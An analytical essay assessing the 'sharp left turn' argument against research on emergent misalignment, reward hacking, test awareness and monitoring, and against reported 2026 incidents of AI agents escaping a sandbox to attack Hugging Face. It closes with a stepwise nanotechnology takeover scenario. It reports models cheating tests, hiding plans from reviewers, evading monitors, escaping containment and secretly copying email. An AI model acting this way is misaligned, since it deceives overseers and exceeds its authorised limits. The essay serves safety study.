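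In most of these experiments the researchers changed the agent's surroundings, but in two of Shah's games the agent changed them through its own skill. In one, the agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed any monster it met. It trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps it often killed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields it no longer needed and missed apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps, which had therefore seen a world without monsters, behaved well.

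The other agent earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back faster the more of them remained. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree and had no way to recover.

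The forest game comes closest to claim 2, since the agent's behaviour went wrong because it had become more capable. It also illustrates claim 3, because the agent's chance to try again depended on whether the damage was reversible. But the agent had improved at only one task, and somewhat more varied training fixed several of the other failures. The games support Krakovna's milder account, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, much better than they support a sharp left turn.

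### Bad code and bad character

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

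The fine-tuned model also changed in ways that surprised researchers. It recommended a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, praised Nazi ideology, and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of ordinary questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The group first reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

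The control experiments suggest that the model's misalignment depended on the apparent motive behind the code. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause misalignment, and it seemed that fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. The group also fine-tuned on lists of numbers written by a model instructed to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. These lists caused misalignment too, mostly when the later questions had the same format as the training data.

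*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also reviews research on the cause. Researchers looking inside a fine-tuned model found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Suppressing such patterns can substantially reduce the misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that learning to behave badly in general is an easier solution for a model than learning to behave badly only when writing code.

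The damage varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activity a question produced inside a model before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no version that taught the model the narrow task equally well and left it better behaved elsewhere.

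Both sides can cite these results. Soares expects the alignment of today's systems to be shallow, and a few thousand examples from one narrow area of programming undid much of a leading company's alignment work. The effect was also nearly absent in weaker models, so it seems to grow with ability. Soares also argues that nothing pulls a system's goals towards the ones its makers intended. But if it is easier for a model to be good or bad all round than to mix the two, training it well in some areas should help in others, which is closer to what Millidge and Carlsmith expect.

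Emergent misalignment isn't an instance of claim 2 on either reading. The model went wrong because people trained it on bad examples, not because it became more capable. Betley and colleagues also distinguish their result from goal misgeneralisation, because the bad behaviour, such as telling a stranger to hire a hitman, is diffuse and serves no particular goal.

### Repairs that hide the problem

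*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mentions an objection to this whole line of work from Minder and colleagues, who argue that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for how companies train models, and want researchers to mix in harmless data. Early results with mixing were reassuring. One team found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that training on a fairly small number of good examples afterwards notably reduced it.

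Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such repairs removed the problem or left it to appear under other conditions. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the usual questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked it to answer the same questions as a text string in Python, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. For GPT-4.1 it was 31%.

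They got a similar result when they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 80% were harmless and the other 20%, all for fish, contained poison. The model behaved well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even after further training on 10,000 good examples, a model could still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

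Another remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it won't learn the behaviour as part of its character. A child who bluffs at cards doesn't conclude that she is a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is allowed. The method prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but misalignment still appeared when prompts included the permission or harmless instructions with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Even GPT-4.1 trained on the control data, in which users had asked for insecure code, gave misaligned answers when the questions mentioned education.

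Dubiński and colleagues think the remedies have some use, since they often lower the rate of bad answers even when the trigger is present. But a developer who had used any of them could see a perfect score on the standard tests and wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed. This gives some support to Soares's warning about a false sense of security. He expects alignment to fail far from the training data, though, whereas these models misbehaved when a question resembled the bad part of it.

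### Cheating that spreads

A model can find its own bad examples through reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a programming model might tamper with the tests that are supposed to check its program. A model that programs better can find more ways to do this, so reward hacking connects rising ability to bad behaviour more directly than training on insecure code does.

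In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's real programming exercises went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training methods are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with public models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and published their results in March 2026 as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

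Researchers gave a model difficult programming problems and left three loopholes in the marking. The model could, for example, end its program with a success signal before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to read "passed". In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the loopholes to the model and told it not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the loopholes.

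All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most settings, despite the instruction. The wider misalignment was real but uneven. One of the worst models averaged 12.8% across the misalignment tests, mostly because of one test in which it had the chance to frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time. On the other tests that Golechha and colleagues list, it scored between 2.5% and 5.5%. When they accidentally combined the two versions, they got some of their most extreme examples of bad behaviour, yet the largest model behaved significantly better than before.

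In two of the models, training on the invented articles raised misalignment before any training on the programming problems. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. The institute suggests several reasons for the differences, including that its models may have been too small. So far, it seems that learned cheating can spread into other bad behaviour, but doesn't do so reliably.

The remedies have a similarly mixed record. Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train its commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues point out that further training on human feedback worked less well, because it left a model aligned in some contexts and misaligned in others. In the institute's experiments, however, the prompt that invited the model to cheat seemed to produce the most misalignment on average. A reader who raised this with Golechha and colleagues noted that it appeared to contradict Anthropic's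 results, but also that the margins of error were wide.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its earlier version. Models trained with a strong penalty of this kind still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning was more likely to describe an honest attempt at the problem, and they were less misaligned elsewhere. A developer who looked only at their reasoning and their scores on other tests might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

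### Whether good behaviour spreads as well

If a few thousand bad examples can worsen a model's behaviour in general, the right examples might improve it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) at the earliest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

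OpenAI then tried the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about AI choosing the aligned action, another on the same number about AI choosing the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three copies to reason about mathematics and code. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have obscured the result.

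On multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on misbehaving AI did better than the copy trained on well-behaved AI. OpenAI speculates that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. When the models had to carry out tasks, the three showed no clear difference.

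This result counts against the hope of making an AI reliably good with morally instructive stories. But as OpenAI trained the models to reason, they became more capable, and their alignment improved on nearly all the conversation tests. The exception was a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The improvement doesn't contradict claim 2, because Soares expects alignment scores to rise before the turn and doesn't claim that every gain in ability reduces alignment.

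In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger and more encouraging study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from a programme run by Anthropic. They set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small public model for about half an hour, checked the score and started again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. After up to 48 hours, the researchers tested the leading methods on material the agents had never seen.

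The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers applied their selected methods to larger models. The best fix for deception worked on a model 4.5 times as large as the one the agents had developed it on. Improving a score on only one test did not produce a fix that generalised, so the agents had to work on several tests of the same failure at once. Similarly, in CoinRun, varied levels taught agents to go for the coin.

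The study bears on claim 2 more directly than most, because claim 2 is about whether techniques keep working on more capable systems, and this technique did. However, the increase in capability was modest. Chen and colleagues also retrained the larger model with the method, so their result didn't depend on good behaviour surviving a rise in ability. Both models were small, of a familiar kind, and far below the level at which Soares expects trouble.

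Another part of the study is closer to the situation developers will face, in which a weaker AI has to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index (158 against 156). After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a combined measure of alignment, while the version Anthropic released, after much more extensive training, scored 72%. But a two-point gap on the index amounts to roughly seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, and a sharp left turn would open a much wider gap between the two AIs.

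All ten reported methods also made the small models worse at following precise instructions, by around ten points or more in half the cases, though the samples were too small to be sure of any single drop. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Although the project aimed to make AI more honest, the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in eight of these they tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method.

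### Models that recognise a test

Nearly all this evidence depends on how models behave in tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Similarly, a driver who knows an examiner is in the car will keep to the speed limit, so the examiner learns little about how that person drives alone. Recognising a test takes situational awareness and some skill at drawing conclusions from small clues, so more capable models are probably better at it.

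Developers already have to allow for models' awareness of being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a March 2026 Anthropic report on such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 during a web-search test. MIRI also observes that current AI agents reason explicitly about how to fool whatever is grading them. In work on their larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made a model more aware of being in a test, because it might raise the model's scores without improving its conduct. OpenAI admits that its study has no such safeguard, so the documents about AI may have made its models better at spotting tests.

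Suppose that half of all models are aligned and always pass a certain test. A misaligned model also passes whenever it recognises the test, but only one time in ten when it doesn't.

| Share of tests a misaligned model recognises | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 91% |
| Half | 55% | 65% |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 52% |

In the last row, passing the test gives the developers almost no information, even though the test itself hasn't changed, but failing it would still be very informative. So as models get better at recognising tests, good results lose their value as evidence, while bad results keep most of theirs. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding something, since it may behave the same way when it isn't being tested.

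A misaligned model might also pass a test without recognising it as one, because the test leaves out the situations in which the model misbehaves. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes passed the standard questions because none of them mentioned the sea. Anthropic investigated why its models had attacked real organisations' computers during badly configured tests in 2026, and concluded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a test with the same kind of faulty set-up, in which the model has no legitimate way to succeed. This should catch a repeat of the same failure, but other failures may appear only in situations that nobody has thought of yet.

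This suspicion weakens some of the good results more than others. Chen's agents did most of their work on models with two to seven billion parameters, and it's hard to believe that models this small were faking good behaviour for a test. The result for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is more open to doubt, even with the check for test awareness. Unfortunately, evidence about strong models like this one matters most for claim 2.

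### Whether anything could count against Soares

Soares imagines a critic asking whether his view is unfalsifiable, since he seems ready to keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. Experiments like these make that question more pressing. Soares answers that he isn't ignoring evidence. He listed his exceptions in advance, including good answers to moral questions, so that he can point back to them when people "crow later and request an update".

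It is reasonable to predict that something will work under some conditions and fail under others. If someone says that a bridge will carry cars but collapse under the first train, a thousand cars crossing safely doesn't prove them wrong. To refute Soares, a critic has to find a test for which the two of them predict different results beforehand.

Soares offers few ways to test his prediction. He says an AI that became superintelligent without a sharp left turn would convince him he was wrong, but by then it would be too late to matter. He also doesn't name his thresholds of ability, so although models have improved a great deal since he wrote this in 2022, only he could say whether they have already passed one. The critics are right to object that his prediction can come true but can't visibly fail.

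His other condition, a better technical understanding of intelligence, gives critics more to investigate. Soares expects trained restraints to fail because they are shallow and nothing repairs them as ability grows. Researchers can study this in steps, without waiting for a sharp left turn. They could develop a technique on one model, apply it unchanged to models two, ten and a hundred times as capable, and see whether the remaining failures grow or shrink. They could also give a model a slightly wrong goal and see whether it moves closer to the right one as it learns more.

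Results like these wouldn't settle the matter, because Soares could reply that the break comes later. But if restraints kept holding over larger and larger steps, he would need an increasingly specific reason to expect them to fail at the next one. The optimists would have more to explain than Soares if the restraints weakened steadily with each step. The steps tested so far are too small for the evidence to favour either side strongly.

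### The experiment that nobody has run

To observe a sharp left turn, researchers would have to take a system whose alignment training had worked and let its abilities grow far beyond that training in many fields at once, without changing the alignment training. None of these studies does that. Langosco's team moved a coin, Betley's changed the training data, and Chen's used a somewhat larger model. OpenAI's study comes closest in its order of events, since it taught its models a good or bad lesson about alignment and then made them more capable. Much of the lesson faded in both cases. But the added ability came from ordinary training in subjects OpenAI had chosen, and the models stayed well within the range of ability that people know how to handle.

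Even Shah's woodcutter, which did outgrow its early training, learned only one skill in a world of ten trees. Its makers could run the experiment 256 times, and nothing outside the program depended on the result. A laboratory couldn't count on either advantage with a system able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology by itself. If Soares is right, an experiment that proved it would also cause the accident he is warning about.

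## Whether people could notice and intervene in time

Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by studying the ones that failed. Steam boilers burst for decades, but there were always people left to work out why and build better ones. According to claim 3, a sharp left turn would not allow this, because people would either not notice the transition or notice it and fail to align the system in time.

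### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that if a weak AI system turns out to be misaligned, it may do damage, but its makers can switch it off, find the fault and train another. A strong enough misaligned system would kill everyone, so developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to do that. He doesn't consider alignment unsolvable, and thinks that with unlimited retries people would discover which ideas worked within a hundred years.

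Developers can't safely practise on a dangerously capable system, so what they teach a weaker system has to carry over to the stronger one. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only in the stronger system. For example, a system can't face a real choice about overpowering its makers until it is able to do so. Developers can simulate the choice for a weaker system, but he expects anything it learns that way to fail to carry over. He also thinks developers can't avoid the problem by building only weaker systems, because two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

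This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, because even if ability rises steadily for ten years, there is still a first day on which a system could win. But a slow rise would help, because the last harmless system would closely resemble the first lethal one.

### What Christiano accepts and what he rejects

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that people get only one critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the different claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. Those failures could prepare people for the critical try, as years of practice prepare a surgeon for her first heart operation. Yudkowsky fears that AI will behave differently on the critical try, in which case the earlier lessons might not apply.

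They disagree about deception in the same way. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AI systems have started to deceive their makers. Christiano replies that people can study deception in advance. He argues that if they never solve it, they will die whatever the other problems are like, and that solving it would let them see and study those problems.

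Christiano also doubts that an AI could become lethal while hiding what it can do. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training weeds out systems that hold back. He expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can invent molecular machines.

His other hope is that AI will greatly speed up alignment research, which he expects it to do by the time it can double the pace of AI research. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI may have reached that point. Chen and colleagues set automated researchers to work on alignment failures and showed that AI can contribute. But METR's estimate doesn't measure whether alignment research has kept up.

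A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that to rely on AI help with research, developers would have to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. That may be hard if whatever makes an AI a good researcher soon makes it a superhuman one.

Christiano's reply also offers limited comfort, because he thinks there is a good chance that AI would take power in an abrupt coup, and that people may get no clear alarm beforehand. A company whose aircraft crash has to fix them before it can sell more, but a company can probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem before it's too late. In his view, having one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists, so people could learn enough in time and still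 not act on it.

### Whether researchers are working on the right problem

Having time to learn helps little if researchers spend it studying something else. In his follow-up post, Soares argues with imaginary versions of his colleagues and warns that he may be misrepresenting their real views. He asks whether each plan would still work after a sharp left turn.

One plan is to train an AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it is plotting anything. Soares sees no reason why truthfulness should survive the sharp left turn better than any other good trait. He thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build an AI that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible, and diamond is a much simpler concept than truth.

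Another plan is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers can correct the first as soon as it considers deception. Soares compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scans might be readable up to the early primates, then become unreadable when one species invented language and abstract mathematics. If the second system became clever enough to still understand the first, people would need some way to keep it honest too.

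Other researchers would divide the work among narrow AI services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expects such services to be too weak to matter, unless one is general enough to raise the same problem. He welcomes research on the inner workings of neural networks, but says researchers could reach their present goals without giving people a way to redirect a mind after the turn. He thinks more highly of John Wentworth's theory that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful. If so, people might be able to understand even an alien mind's concepts. Soares doubts that this approach will work, but he thinks it at least addresses the right problem.

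Soares presents the best objection himself, through an imaginary version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Each step of training could make a system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved, so that the two improve together. Soares answers that he expects many of the gains in capability to come from outside training, as they did for humans through culture. His verdict on the whole field depends on this expectation. If developers' own training keeps supplying most of an AI's ability, several of the plans he dismisses look much more promising.

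### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet, but the agents got out. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By METR's count, about 700 agents took part. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times in *‘Significant loss of control’*, says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

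Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. It traced the attack to its agents the next day and, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, announced its involvement on 21 July.

Inattention seems to explain this failure to notice better than speed does. Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced models, during internal use and their main training runs. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since widened the monitoring and added software that inspects a model's internal activity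 as the model produces each fragment of text.

Other companies had similar surprises. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. After questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both cases. Google's late announcement left other developers without a warning they could have used, though it doesn't prove that Google noticed late. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

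People also have to recognise what they are seeing. When agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently say whose agents they were. False alarms also happen. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and a large bank, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

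Better monitoring can close many of these gaps, but outsiders keep finding more. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A system capable enough for a sharp left turn could presumably search for such weaknesses itself.

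### What the companies did once they knew

The events after July are relevant to the second path, in which people notice a problem but can't fix it in time. According to an incident notice from OpenAI (2026), the main model in the attack was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, so people could still turn off a misbehaving system once they had identified it.

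OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. OpenAI wanted to use the smaller runs to collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This resembles Christiano's recommendation to learn from a weaker system before building a stronger one. Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

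OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI caught this escape much sooner than the one in July, but its new defences did not prevent it.

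At the end of September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that a company can find a fault before release and give up a product because of it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. That may be enough time to repair a particular fault, but it is very little time to develop a new kind of alignment method, which people would need if claim 2 is true.

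Much of the work during the pauses went into containing and monitoring the models. This may limit the harm they do, but it doesn't make them any more aligned. Containment is useful because it gives researchers time to work on alignment.

Developers sometimes don't know what they would have to change to fix a problem. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

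Greater ability has also brought new faults. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but in July OpenAI described a newer model that often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside those limits. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that some problems stay hidden until systems become more capable. It also fits Christiano's view that people can learn from problems in systems too weak to kill them. OpenAI found this problem in internal use and could change its later releases.

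### Whether they would slow down

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says a delay would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

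So far his company has committed to much less. On 30 November, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that no incident prompted the delay, which is encouraging, because waiting for an incident won't work if the first serious one is lethal. But six weeks is a small part of a year or two, and at the recent rate of progress it amounts to less than two points on Epoch's index.

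On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. They want common standards so that a company that takes longer over safety doesn't lose out to faster rivals. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, so developers may feel unable to take precautions even when they know which ones are needed.

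Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Amodei never explains why he expects to find out if safe development is impossible, or why he would then stop. This gap is serious because, on Soares's view, there may be few warning signs before the turn, so a promise to react to them may never be triggered.

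Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, which might help people notice problems. Mowshowitz says the access has fallen short of this, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

If people are too slow, other AI systems might monitor AI for them. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control through AI monitoring, while aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The plan also requires systems that are aligned at the start and stay aligned as they improve.

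### Why surviving a failure is weak evidence

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but that isn't evidence that people could cope with a misaligned AI able to kill everyone. OpenAI's agents had no such ability, so people would have survived the attack whether or not they could cope with an AI that had it.

Amodei similarly argues that a swarm as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. That forecast may prove wrong, but he is right that the agents' limited ability kept the damage down. OpenAI's response did not limit the damage, since the attack had ended before the company noticed it.

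The way people responded is better evidence than the outcome. If they are slow to notice agents that make little effort to hide, they will probably be slow to notice agents that try hard to. But noticing careless agents quickly is little evidence that they would notice careful ones. The July attack is therefore fairly strong evidence that people weren't ready, while the quicker response in September is only modest evidence that they are becoming ready.

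A better sign would be developers finding the faults in increasingly capable models before outsiders do. That would support Christiano's belief that people can learn enough beforehand, though the record could not include a system able to kill everyone.

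## The nanotechnology scenario, step by step

No AI has yet been able to kill everyone, so any account of how one might do it has to rely on physics and biology. In Yudkowsky's usual account, the AI starts a chain of molecular machines in which each generation builds a better one. Most of this idea comes from 1980s writing about nanotechnology, long before Yudkowsky used it in an argument about AI.

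### Tools that build smaller tools

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture in California about working on a very small scale. Feynman (1960) wrote in the published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, that the laws of physics don't seem to prevent people from arranging matter atom by atom, and that people hadn't done it because they are too big.

Feynman suggested making mechanical hands a quarter of normal size that copy an operator's movements. These hands would build quarter-size tools, then another set of hands a quarter the size of the first. After six rounds, the tools would be about 4,000 times smaller than the originals. If every set of hands made ten of the next size, there would be a million sets by then. A billion lathes this small would contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman warned that tiny parts would stick together,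 and that the operator would have to improve the tools' accuracy at each size before making the next.

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed starting with machines that are already the size of molecules. Living cells contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and string together small molecules called amino acids. The resulting chains are proteins, many of which fold into shapes that can cut, join or move other molecules. Drexler (1981) argued in *Molecular engineering* that chemists who could design proteins could build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision.

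His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* describes the later stages. Protein machines would build a second generation of machines from tougher materials, much as people used their hands to make steel tongs for holding things that would burn their fingers. Some of these new machines would be "assemblers", programmable devices that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers. The first machines might assemble themselves. Biologists had already separated ribosomes into more than 50 molecules and mixed these in test tubes, where they formed working ribosomes again.

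Drexler also warned that tough artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this danger "grey goo". Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, quotes Drexler's warning in a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) is more technical. It explores nanofactories, programmable systems that could fit on a desk and would build products by guiding molecules into place. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, cites estimates from the book that a nanofactory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours and that a production system could double itself in the same time.

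In 2004 Drexler argued in a paper that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported. He later told GiveWell that grey goo couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design it deliberately. But in Yudkowsky's scenario an AI does design such machines deliberately, and Drexler accepts that the laws of physics allow them.

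### The five steps

*Engines of Creation* suggested that nanotechnology might help people create thinking machines. Yudkowsky reversed the order, so that a thinking machine creates nanotechnology. In a version of his scenario from roughly a decade before his 2022 list, a superintelligence looks for the fastest way to gain power in the real world and doesn't earn money first. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and combines the results into something like an artificial ribosome, which it controls with sound. This builds a second stage of machines, which build a third, which build machines out of diamondoid. That version ends with the AI able to arrange atoms however it likes. The 2022 version has fewer steps and ends with the machines killing everyone.

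Strictly, diamondoids are a family of hydrocarbons with cage-shaped molecules, but in this debate the word means any very stiff, strongly bonded material. The "diamondoid bacteria" of the 2022 version are tiny machines, not living things.

The scenario has five steps, and each is a premise that someone could deny:

1. The AI designs proteins that can work together as parts of a machine.
2. It gets them made through ordinary commercial services, with help from people who don't know what they are helping to build.
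3. The proteins come together as a first generation of machines that can follow instructions.
4. These machines build better ones from stronger materials, perhaps over several generations.
5. The final machines copy themselves outdoors, spread without anyone noticing, and kill everyone at once.

Step 1 used to look like an obvious weakness, because in 1986 no computer program could predict how a long natural protein would fold. Drexler answered that engineers have an easier task than scientists because they can choose proteins that fold predictably. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking whether even a superintelligence could solve the folding problem without computers the size of planets. He hears this less often since DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The objection is now much weaker, but knowing a protein's shape isn't the same as being able to design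 a machine.

Step 2 requires little new technology, since companies already sell these services. Step 3 has a partial precedent in the ribosomes that reassembled in test tubes, although their parts had already evolved to fit together.

Step 4 has the weakest precedent. Drexler himself observed that no cell makes diamond fibre. He explained that life can't easily replace its basic machinery because it has to keep running while it changes, like a factory that must never close.

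### Why Yudkowsky calls it a lower bound

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. Yudkowsky could accept such a figure without being much reassured, because he isn't predicting that an AI would use this method.

Yudkowsky treats nanotechnology as a known path to overwhelming power, which sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. Similarly, if a known path leads to the top of a mountain in six hours, an expert climber who knows about it can reach the top in six hours or less, by that path or another. We can use the path to limit our estimate of how long she needs, but not to predict which route she will take.

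The argument fails if these steps can't lead to advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky relies on analyses like Drexler's, which used deliberately cautious assumptions. For example, Drexler analysed computers made of sliding rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones. If a clumsy design would work well enough, a better one should too.

But these calculations are only about what could exist, and steps 1 to 4 also require that an AI be able to build it. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that even if physics allows this technology, early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build it. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could. The lower bound therefore depends on that guess as well as on the calculations.

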